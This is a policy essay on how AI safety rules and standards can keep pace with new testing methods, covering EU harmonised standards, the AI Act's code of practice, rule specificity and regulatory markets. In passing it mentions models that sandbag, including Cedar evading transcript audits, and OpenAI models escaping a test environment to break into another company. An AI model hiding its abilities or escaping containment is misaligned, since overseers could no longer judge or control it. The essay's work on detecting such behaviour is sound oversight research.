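Many laws leave technical detail to a referenced standard, which a private body usually writes. A dated reference covers only the edition it names, while an undated reference covers the latest edition, whatever it contains.

With a dated reference, an official has to act before a new edition has any legal effect. American federal agencies may incorporate only the edition they have approved, and much of OSHA's rule on flammable liquids still follows a fire code from 1969. An undated reference removes that step, but it lets a private committee change what the law requires without official review. If a law made an undated reference to a safety benchmark and the benchmark's makers relaxed the grading, every developer's legal duty would immediately become easier to meet.

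The EU relies on references to dated versions of standards, with a public check. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission, this means that public authorities must prove that the product does not comply. The presumption is a considerable advantage, since a British sawmill that departs from an approved code has to prove its own case.

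The privilege begins only when the European Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Until then, following the standard has no legal effect, however good its engineering. The Commission explained why in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Private bodies draft the standards and the Commission cannot dictate their technical content, but before citing a standard it must check that the text delivers what the legislation requires.

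Once cited, a harmonised standard is part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). Member states and the European Parliament can then object to it, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission's citation covers a particular edition of a standard. If a committee published a better edition in 2028, a provider that adopted it immediately would have no presumption of conformity for the new parts until the Commission had reviewed and cited them. Until then, a provider that stayed with the old edition would keep its presumption. European standards bodies normally reconsider a standard only about every five years, so this is a slow way to bring in new tests.

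### The AI Act's late standards

Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked them to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, robustness and cybersecurity. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The committee couldn't simply adopt the existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission had judged it unsuitable on the grounds that its concept of risk differs fundamentally from the act's.

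In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, when anyone concerned can comment, it could skip the final vote. The committee would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition, so it might publish text that it already knew how to improve. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments.

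Meanwhile, legislators postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support, and gave the missing standards as one reason. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026. (The Parliament's timeline dates its adoption to 29 May, which looks like a slip.)

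| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |

JTC 21 has so far produced one cited standard and is still working on the rest. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. That was 41 months after the original request. The Commission hasn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, so frontier developers can't yet obtain a presumption of conformity under Article 55.

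A quality management system is a set of procedures for running a company, and these go out of date slowly. Tests of frontier models would be harder to standardise. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements about the product instead of the firm's competence. These criteria suit simple products such as kettles, but the best known way to look for sandbagging depends a lot on the skill of the people looking. A committee that followed the checklist would probably end up prescribing a fixed test, so I think the Commission is right not to hurry.

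### Revising the EU code

For general-purpose models, the European Commission relies on the code of practice. It plans to review the code at least every two years, with the first review due by July 2027, and may propose a streamlined process. In a separate set of answers, the Commission accepts that the code will need periodic updates, even though its drafters tried to make it future-proof.

Those authors had asked for a more definite arrangement. In the statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended three things:

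- regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts but less work than the original nine months of drafting
- emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "only in very rare and exceptional cases"
- continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops

The Commission has adopted a version of the first and begun to publish guidance. It does not mention an emergency route in its description of the review process.

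By late November 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had started a formal revision. Uuk reports that the AI Office presented the act's Advisory Forum that month with a survey of recent developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. A review could draw on this survey. But the office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the New York Times report, and the people who wrote the code wanted 100.

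A revision also needs the companies' consent. The Commission will invite signatories to sign the new text, and any of them may withdraw at any time. A developer that disliked a new test could refuse to sign and try to show compliance another way. The Commission therefore has to keep the code attractive enough to sign, which gives the largest developers some influence over each update.

### The developer's yearly assessment

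The Commission may leave two years between its reviews of the code, but Measure 1.3 requires signatory developers to assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework has become inadequate or that they aren't following it.

The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the developer considers whether its methods suit the risks of its current models and of those it expects over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists and explains any departures from the framework and plans how to correct them. It must then update the framework without undue delay to keep it at least state of the art.

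A method that appears at a random point in the year waits only six months on average for the next assessment. The drawback is that the developer assesses itself. Measure 1.3 gives examples of what should prompt an early assessment, such as serious incidents, weaker safeguards and new capabilities, but a better test is not among them. (The code does list better evaluation methods as a reason to update the report on a particular model.)

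Two other measures could help. Measure 3.1 requires developers to gather outside information about each risk and suggests literature reviews, so a team that does a proper review should find the new test. Measure 7.2 requires a developer to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. A developer could write that its case fails if someone shows that a model can keep hiding its abilities after fine-tuning. The case would then expire when that evidence appeared instead of on a fixed date.

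### How Europe updates its pollution limits

The EU has long turned the best known methods into detailed requirements. Under its Industrial Emissions Directive, large factories and power plants must keep their emissions within levels achievable with the "best available techniques". A technique counts as available only if the industry could use it at a viable cost.

A bureau in Seville, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, organises a working group of officials, companies and environmental organisations for each industry. The group collects emissions data from operating plants and comments on drafts. At a final meeting, it agrees which techniques are best and what range of emissions plants achieve with them. Member states vote on the conclusions and the Commission publishes them. Plants are legally required only to keep their emissions within the range, and may use any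 technique to do so.

The process is slow because it is thorough. The Commission aims to revise each reference document within eight years, and plants then have four years to comply. The Commission adopted the first document for large power plants in 2006, began revising it in 2011 and published new conclusions in 2017. Plants had to meet them by 2021. Poland challenged the conclusions in court and won in January 2021 because the Commission had used the wrong voting rule. The court left the conclusions in force while the Commission adopted them again.

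Each document also has a chapter on emerging techniques, which could protect the environment better than current ones, or equally well at lower cost, but aren't yet in commercial use. Nobody has to adopt them. Since a reform in 2024, authorities can relax a plant's limits for up to 30 months, up from nine, while the plant tests an emerging technique.

An AI regulator could adopt a similar chapter without the eight-year cycle. It could list fine-tuning on worked answers as an emerging test for sandbagging, and note that the evidence comes from one contest and needs replication. Developers could then use the test in place of a routine check for a limited period. The rest of the system would transfer less well to AI, because a working group can compare data from hundreds of power plants but only from a handful of frontier developers.

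### How long a new method waits

Suppose the EU code named its tests, and a new test could become compulsory only through a revision. Drafting starts every 24 months and takes nine, as it did the first time. Developers then get six months to switch, which is an assumption. A method that appears at a random time waits 12 months on average for drafting to start:

12 + 9 + 6 = 27 months

A new method waits at least 15 months, and one that appears just after drafting starts, too late for the drafters to consider, waits 24 + 9 + 6 = 39 months.

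| Process | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year cycle, nine months of drafting | 27 months | 39 months |
| Yearly cycle, nine months of drafting | 21 months | 27 months |
| Two-year cycle, three months of drafting | 21 months | 33 months |
| Two-year cycle, but drafters accept a good method only half the time | 51 months | No limit |
| Eight-year cycle, four years of drafting, four years to comply | 12 years | 16 years |

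Doubling the number of reviews saves six months on average, as does shortening drafting to three months. Each failure to recognise a good method adds another two years, so a regulator that can afford either more frequent reviews or better reviewers, but not both, should probably choose better reviewers.

Taylor and colleagues published their sandbagging contest in late 2025. If drafting began in July 2027, a requirement to use their method would take effect in October 2028, almost three years after the paper.

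AI testing has changed a lot in less time than that. When the code appeared in July 2025, its authors named o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had apparently saturated one of its tests for influence campaigns. In between, a red team beat transcript audits, and other researchers proposed at least two new ways to detect sandbagging.

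METR, which evaluates frontier models, estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks these models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would double nearly four times in the 27 months between a test's publication and the date it became compulsory. If models could complete tasks that take a skilled person an hour when the test was published, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours by the time it was compulsory.

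The calculation applies only to methods that a rule names. The code actually requires developers to use the state of the art, so the AI Office could expect them to use a new method as soon as the evidence for it was good enough. Willing developers can also adopt a new method without waiting for a requirement. But if a rule named a test that had stopped working, even willing developers would have to keep running it throughout the same delay.

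### What frequent updating costs

If a test costs €3 million to set up and remains acceptable for four years, it costs the developer €750,000 a year. If the rules change every year and each change requires a new test, the developer pays €3 million a year. A developer that expects a revision soon may sensibly put off buying any new test, even one better than its current test. Reviews of the code were meant to take place at regular intervals, partly to make the rules more predictable for companies.

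Every revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. While experts were drafting the code, campaigners complained that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the work had conflicts of interest, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). One of the campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, separately complained that large technology companies dominate JTC 21.

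The Commission answered that complaint with questionnaire results in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's members. I don't find this very reassuring, because the members' affiliations aren't public, the Commission holds no official figures, and an "independent" expert may have clients in the industry.

More frequent rounds of revision would favour organisations that can afford to attend them all. The EU gives the European consumer organisation for standards about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation about €366,000. This money has to cover every subject, from toys to AI, while a large developer can assign several full-time employees to AI standards alone.

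Private drafting also weakens democratic control. Nobody elects the members of JTC 21, and the public can't read its agendas or minutes. The European Ombudsman raised this lack of access with the Commission during the inquiry. The Commission argues that drafts aren't yet law and that publishing the preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. However, the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards that form part of EU law, even though standards bodies normally sell them.

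The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and said that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Openness matters most where a standard would decide how much risk is acceptable. A private committee can choose between two ways of measuring a model's abilities on mainly technical grounds, but voters would expect their representatives to decide how dangerous a model may be.

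## Choosing how specific a requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues propose eight questions for policymakers to ask before deciding how specific to make a requirement. One is how often the requirement will need to change. A requirement that names a test may need frequent updating, while a general duty can stay the same for decades. They apply the questions to one requirement at a time, because the same law can sensibly be precise about reporting and vague about testing.

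### How specific, and who fills in the detail

The first decision is how specific a requirement should be at most. Four questions bear on it:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do developers' incentives match the aim of the rule?

A detailed rule makes sense when people understand both the risk and the remedy. A need for legal certainty also usually favors detailed rules, although a company may find a plain principle easier to follow than a long list of technical rules. If developers have poor incentives, the regulator should either prescribe what they do or supervise them closely.

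The second decision is whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail. Policymakers compare what each body knows, how easily it can update its text, whether its incentives match the public interest, and whether the body above can oversee it. For example, a standards body full of company employees might neglect harm to outsiders, and a regulator worried only about accidents might neglect how much its rules slow innovation.

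Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. They were quite uncertain about each practice's exact position.

| Practice | How specific, as of 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie safeguards to capabilities | Abstract | Experts disagree about thresholds and safeguards |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | The science is new, and the best elicitation differs between models |
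| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are new |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI flaws | Reward schemes for finding software bugs are well established |
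| Marks that identify AI-generated material | Rather specific, except for new uses such as agents | Standards from other fields can be adapted |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will change |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract for now | Nobody knows all the ways data can make a model dangerous |

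The scale mixes how precise a requirement is with whether it prescribes a method. For misuse, the suggestion is that standards bodies set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks. Such an objective could be very precise and still leave the method open, yet it counts as "abstract" on this scale.

### Principles first, and seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues advise legislators to begin with binding principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level. They recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, perhaps with officials permanently based in developers' offices, and that governments urgently build their expertise. They think the requirements should become more like rules as best practices emerge.

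American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, shifting from detailed requirements towards principles from the 1990s. The detailed requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident. But AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, whereas nuclear regulators started out knowing more because the military had developed the technology.

The advice rests on seven assumptions, and its proponents say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is contested.

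| Assumption in 2024 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Holds. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company in July |
| Many safety practices are still new | Holds for sandbagging tests, much less for encryption and access control |
| Developers are best placed to innovate on safety | Weaker. Outside researchers now expose important flaws |
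| Developers' incentives don't match the public interest | Holds, with several weakened commitments as evidence |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds, though the EU's AI Office can now demand documents |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Holds for the largest companies only |

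The third assumption has weakened but has not failed. Outside researchers helped run the contest that exposed the limits of transcript audits, but Anthropic was a partner, and outsiders still need a developer's permission to train a closed model.

The general statement that a failed assumption favours rules doesn't hold for incentives. If developers' incentives matched the public interest, the framework's fourth question would suggest less specific requirements. The finding that they don't match can support either rules or close oversight, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge.

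The sixth assumption matters most, because the whole approach relies on reviewers who can reject a weak method. To reject a transcript audit, a reviewer has to know that Cedar, a model trained to sandbag, got past such methods, and somebody who knows that could write much of a better rule. Judging a method is still easier than writing a rule in one respect, because the judgement only has to fit one model, while a rule has to suit every developer until its next revision. But a regulator has to repeat the judgement for every release. If ten developers each released four models a year, the AI Office's safety unit of about 40 people would have about one assessment per person each year. With a hundred developers, it would have about ten per person.

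Whether the last assumption holds also depends on the number of developers. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect the requirements to cover a handful of rich companies. If the EU's compute threshold comes to cover hundreds of models, as the code's drafters fear, some developers won't have the lawyers or researchers to interpret an open-ended duty.

These partial failures concern particular practices and companies. They support more detailed rules for security and for smaller developers, but they are weak grounds for prescribing how a leading developer should look for hidden abilities.

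### Enforceable rules now

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants binding federal standards without waiting for practices to mature, and argues that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text". Its most persuasive example, about legal certainty, is from June 2026, when the federal government in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group calls this de facto licensing and wants a defined procedure for pausing or restricting a model.

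A developer in that position can't know beforehand which evidence would satisfy the government. A written rule about who may stop a release, and on what grounds, would help even if it didn't specify a test. So the group and the advocates of principles agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Both want developers to have binding duties and officials to have the power to enforce them. They differ mainly on how much the government should write down at the start.

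*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring system that favors detail more strongly. It would grade a country's AI policies on 25 criteria, each divided into items that an evaluator marks from 1 to 5. Vague safety standards get a 2, and "highly specific" ones with detailed technical requirements get a 5. For red-teaming, the top mark requires particular methodologies and scenarios. China's generative AI standard would probably score well for specificity, but it would lose marks elsewhere because it has no test for weapons misuse.

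The scoring system also rewards adaptability, about as much as it rewards specificity. Under its default weights, raising a government's scores from 2 to 5 on the three measures that most directly reward specificity (safety standards, red-teaming and clarity) adds 0.17 points to the overall score. The same increase on the two measures of adaptability adds 0.18. A government with detailed tests and a vague plan for updating them would therefore score about the same as one with vague tests and an excellent plan.

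That seems too generous to the first government, because a detailed test can do harm as it becomes outdated if there is no good way to replace it. Prabhakar and colleagues say that they grade policies as written and don't estimate their results, and nobody has yet applied the system to a country's complete set of policies. But if governments started competing for higher grades, some might name red-teaming methods just to get them.

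### Leaving the details to experts

Other proposals keep the detail out of legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper, recommends that Parliament leave thresholds, evaluation metrics, model access and reporting formats to well-resourced expert authorities. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) also recommends that Britain adopt principles that aren't too prescriptive about method. Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that compute thresholds need to be easy to update, because compute can be counted but may stop tracking risk.

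In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would stay within them. Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as those commitments, but the Tony Blair Institute paper warns that some of the commitments would be hard to turn into legal duties, and that Parliament shouldn't limit itself by writing them into primary legislation.

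Delegation only works if whoever receives the work is competent to do it. As of 2024, the British government had allocated £400 million to its AI Safety Institute through the end of the decade, but only £10 million to start building AI expertise at existing regulators. The position paper still recommends against making the institute a regulator, because companies cooperate with it as an independent technical body. The institute's staff, who understand the tests, would therefore advise, while another body would have to enforce the requirements.

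Technical experts also can't settle every detail. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) give the example of an international technical report on bias in AI, which lists statistical measures of unequal treatment. Engineers can calculate these measures, but courts and legislatures normally decide which kinds of unequal treatment are unlawful. Their objection applies more to deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much than to choosing between two sandbagging tests.

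### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed that the government set the outcomes and license several private regulators to devise the tests and requirements. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would check whether the companies each regulator supervises reach the outcomes, and could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

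To reduce the risk from biological weapons, the government would set a date by which each frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. An expert group would license firms whose work justifies "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks can't make a model substantially useful to terrorists. The group would decide how to interpret this standard and could add measurements as the science improved.

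This would give outside inventors of safety tests customers who have to buy, which they mostly lack. But Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, with the licence guaranteeing quality, so a firm that invented a more revealing but more expensive test would gain from it only if the licensing group raised its standard. Much would again depend on whether that group kept up with research.

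Hadfield and Clark also describe how the market could fail. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, they can't support many competing regulators. Private regulators might help their clients cheat. Governments might neglect to oversee the private regulators, as they did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with the delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated, though the proposal would put Anthropic under more outside control than it is now.

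The way the government pays the private regulators could also ruin the scheme. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and developers see that choice before deciding whether to be safe. In the main example, good detection costs the regulator 1 unit and finds 60% of unsafe developers. A regulator that doesn't invest finds none. The government pays 1.2 units per company.

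| Regulator's choice | Developers' response | Profit if paid only for catching unsafe developers | Profit if paid unless it misses an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests | They become safe | −1, because there is nobody to catch | 0.2 |
| Doesn't invest | They stay unsafe | 0 | 0, because it loses the payment |

A regulator paid a bounty for each catch earns less when it deters bad behaviour, so regulators stop investing and developers go back to being unsafe. Under the second scheme, which Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", regulators benefit from investing. In their simulations, many but not all regulators invested, and the scheme sometimes slowed companies down when the risk was low.

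This warning comes from game theory and has no field evidence behind it. The simulations have 50 developers and 50 regulators that copy their more successful peers, which is very different from the frontier AI industry. The recommended payment scheme also works only if the government finds out what a private regulator missed. If a model sandbagged, people might not notice until someone used the hidden ability. Officials could run spot checks on a few models, but they would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

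Americans for Responsible Innovation raises the more immediate problem that no independent private market for this kind of assurance exists yet. It wants the government to do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved firms. That order makes sense because officials who had done the checking themselves would be better at noticing when a private firm did it badly.

### Model weights and hidden abilities

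A regulator might want to write detailed requirements both for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and for testing for hidden abilities. The framework's questions have different answers for the two.

| Question | Protecting model weights | Testing for hidden abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Do people understand the risk? | Mostly. Thieves copy files, steal passwords or recruit staff | Partly. Researchers can build sandbagging models but don't know how often ordinary training produces them |
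| Is it clear what helps? | Yes for encryption and access control | Only tentatively. The best evidence for training on worked answers is one contest |
| How much certainty do developers need? | A lot, because secure hardware takes time to buy and install | Less, because a developer can change a test between releases |
| Do their incentives fit? | Fairly well, since theft also hurts the developer | Badly, since a better test can delay a release |
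| Who has the expertise? | Security agencies and companies | Developers and a few outside researchers |
| How quickly does good practice change? | Over years for the basic measures | Sometimes within months |

To protect model weights, a regulator or standards body could specify basic measures with help from national security agencies, which know more than most companies about attacks by foreign states. The EU code lists measures of this kind. Its list is more detailed than the code's position in the middle of the range from outcome-based to method-prescriptive rules might suggest, probably because "security" covers both mature techniques and new problems. A rule can safely specify encryption, but it should leave open how companies defend against attacks specific to AI, such as training a copy of a model on its answers.

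A named procedure for finding hidden abilities could soon be out of date, and it may suit one model but not another. These are good reasons for an outcome-based requirement not to underestimate what a model can do, enforced by a reviewer who can reject weak evidence.

But the proposal to keep even voluntary standards abstract takes too little account of incentives. Five of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had published nothing about how they elicited their models' abilities. An open duty might take years to change that if the reviewer is inexperienced. A small compulsory test could change it at the next release, provided it didn't replace the wider duty.

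### A named minimum with an open duty above it

Such a rule might read: "Before release, the developer must fine-tune a copy of the model for its weapons tests and record the scores. It must also use any other methods it needs to avoid underestimating the model's abilities." An inspector can check the first requirement immediately, and the second lets the reviewer ask for other methods.

The minimum test will still become outdated, but the harm is limited. Suppose it costs €50,000 per model and a developer releases six models a year. If the test stopped working and officials took 27 months to remove it, the developer would waste about €675,000. A large company could afford that, and it would still have had to run a better test throughout. Under a rule that named only the old test, the better one would have been optional. The minimum test should therefore be cheap, and it should have an expiry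 date so that it doesn't stay in force indefinitely by default.

The main danger is that everyone treats the minimum as the whole duty, as many English builders treated their fire guidance. The regulator can make this less likely by stating that passing the minimum is not evidence of meeting the open duty. This gives developers less certainty than a deemed-to-comply route, under which passing the minimum would count as meeting the duty. The regulator could reasonably offer that certainty to a small developer whose models are well behind the frontier by accepting the minimum alone.

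### A published test of equivalence

An equivalence clause is of little use until someone specifies how to show that two methods are equivalent. This is fairly easy for a device that stores encryption keys, because accredited laboratories already test such hardware against FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard, and a regulator could accept their certificates.

To check methods for finding hidden abilities, a regulator could keep a collection of models that researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A developer would try its alternative to the named method on these models, and the regulator would accept the alternative if it exposed the hidden abilities about as often as the named one did. Acceptance should count as full compliance, which it does not under China's 2024 standard.

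The collection would have to be large. Suppose the named method works on 80% of the models, and the regulator will accept an alternative that is up to ten percentage points worse. If the two methods are equally good, a test needs about 200 models per method to have an 80% chance of showing that the alternative is within that limit, at the usual 5% significance level. If the regulator accepts a gap of twenty points, the number falls to about 50. Trying both methods on the same models could reduce it further, but the British contest covered only ten models.

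Developers might also tune their methods to the collection, so the regulator would need to keep some models secret and replace them regularly. Even then, hidden abilities may be easier to uncover in models trained to sandbag than in real sandbaggers. Passing a published test would show that a new method is as good as the old one on known cases, which is a much fairer requirement than proof that the method always works.

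### Paying to validate new methods

No single developer has much reason to pay for 200 sandbagging models that its competitors could also use. The Australian timber industry solved a similar problem by sharing the cost of its fire tests. For AI safety methods, a government is probably a better funder than the industry, because the public gets much of the benefit and developers may not want to show that an expensive test works.

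At the contest's rate of 48 person-hours per model, trying one method on 200 models would take 9,600 hours, or between five and six years of one person's work. Preparing the models would cost extra. A public institute with a budget in the hundreds of millions could still afford to do this for several methods, and could publish the failures as well as the successes. Developers and reviewers would then have the same evidence, and a small company could adopt a method without first proving that it works.

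Public money can also encourage people to invent the methods. The Tony Blair Institute paper suggests that advance market commitments could help build a market in AI assurance. Under such a commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at an agreed price, if somebody makes it to a set standard. For example, it could promise to pay for the first hundred uses of any sandbagging test that clearly beats the current one on its collection of models. An outside laboratory would then have a reason to develop a test that no developer had asked for. The payment should depend on results with models the laboratory has never seen.
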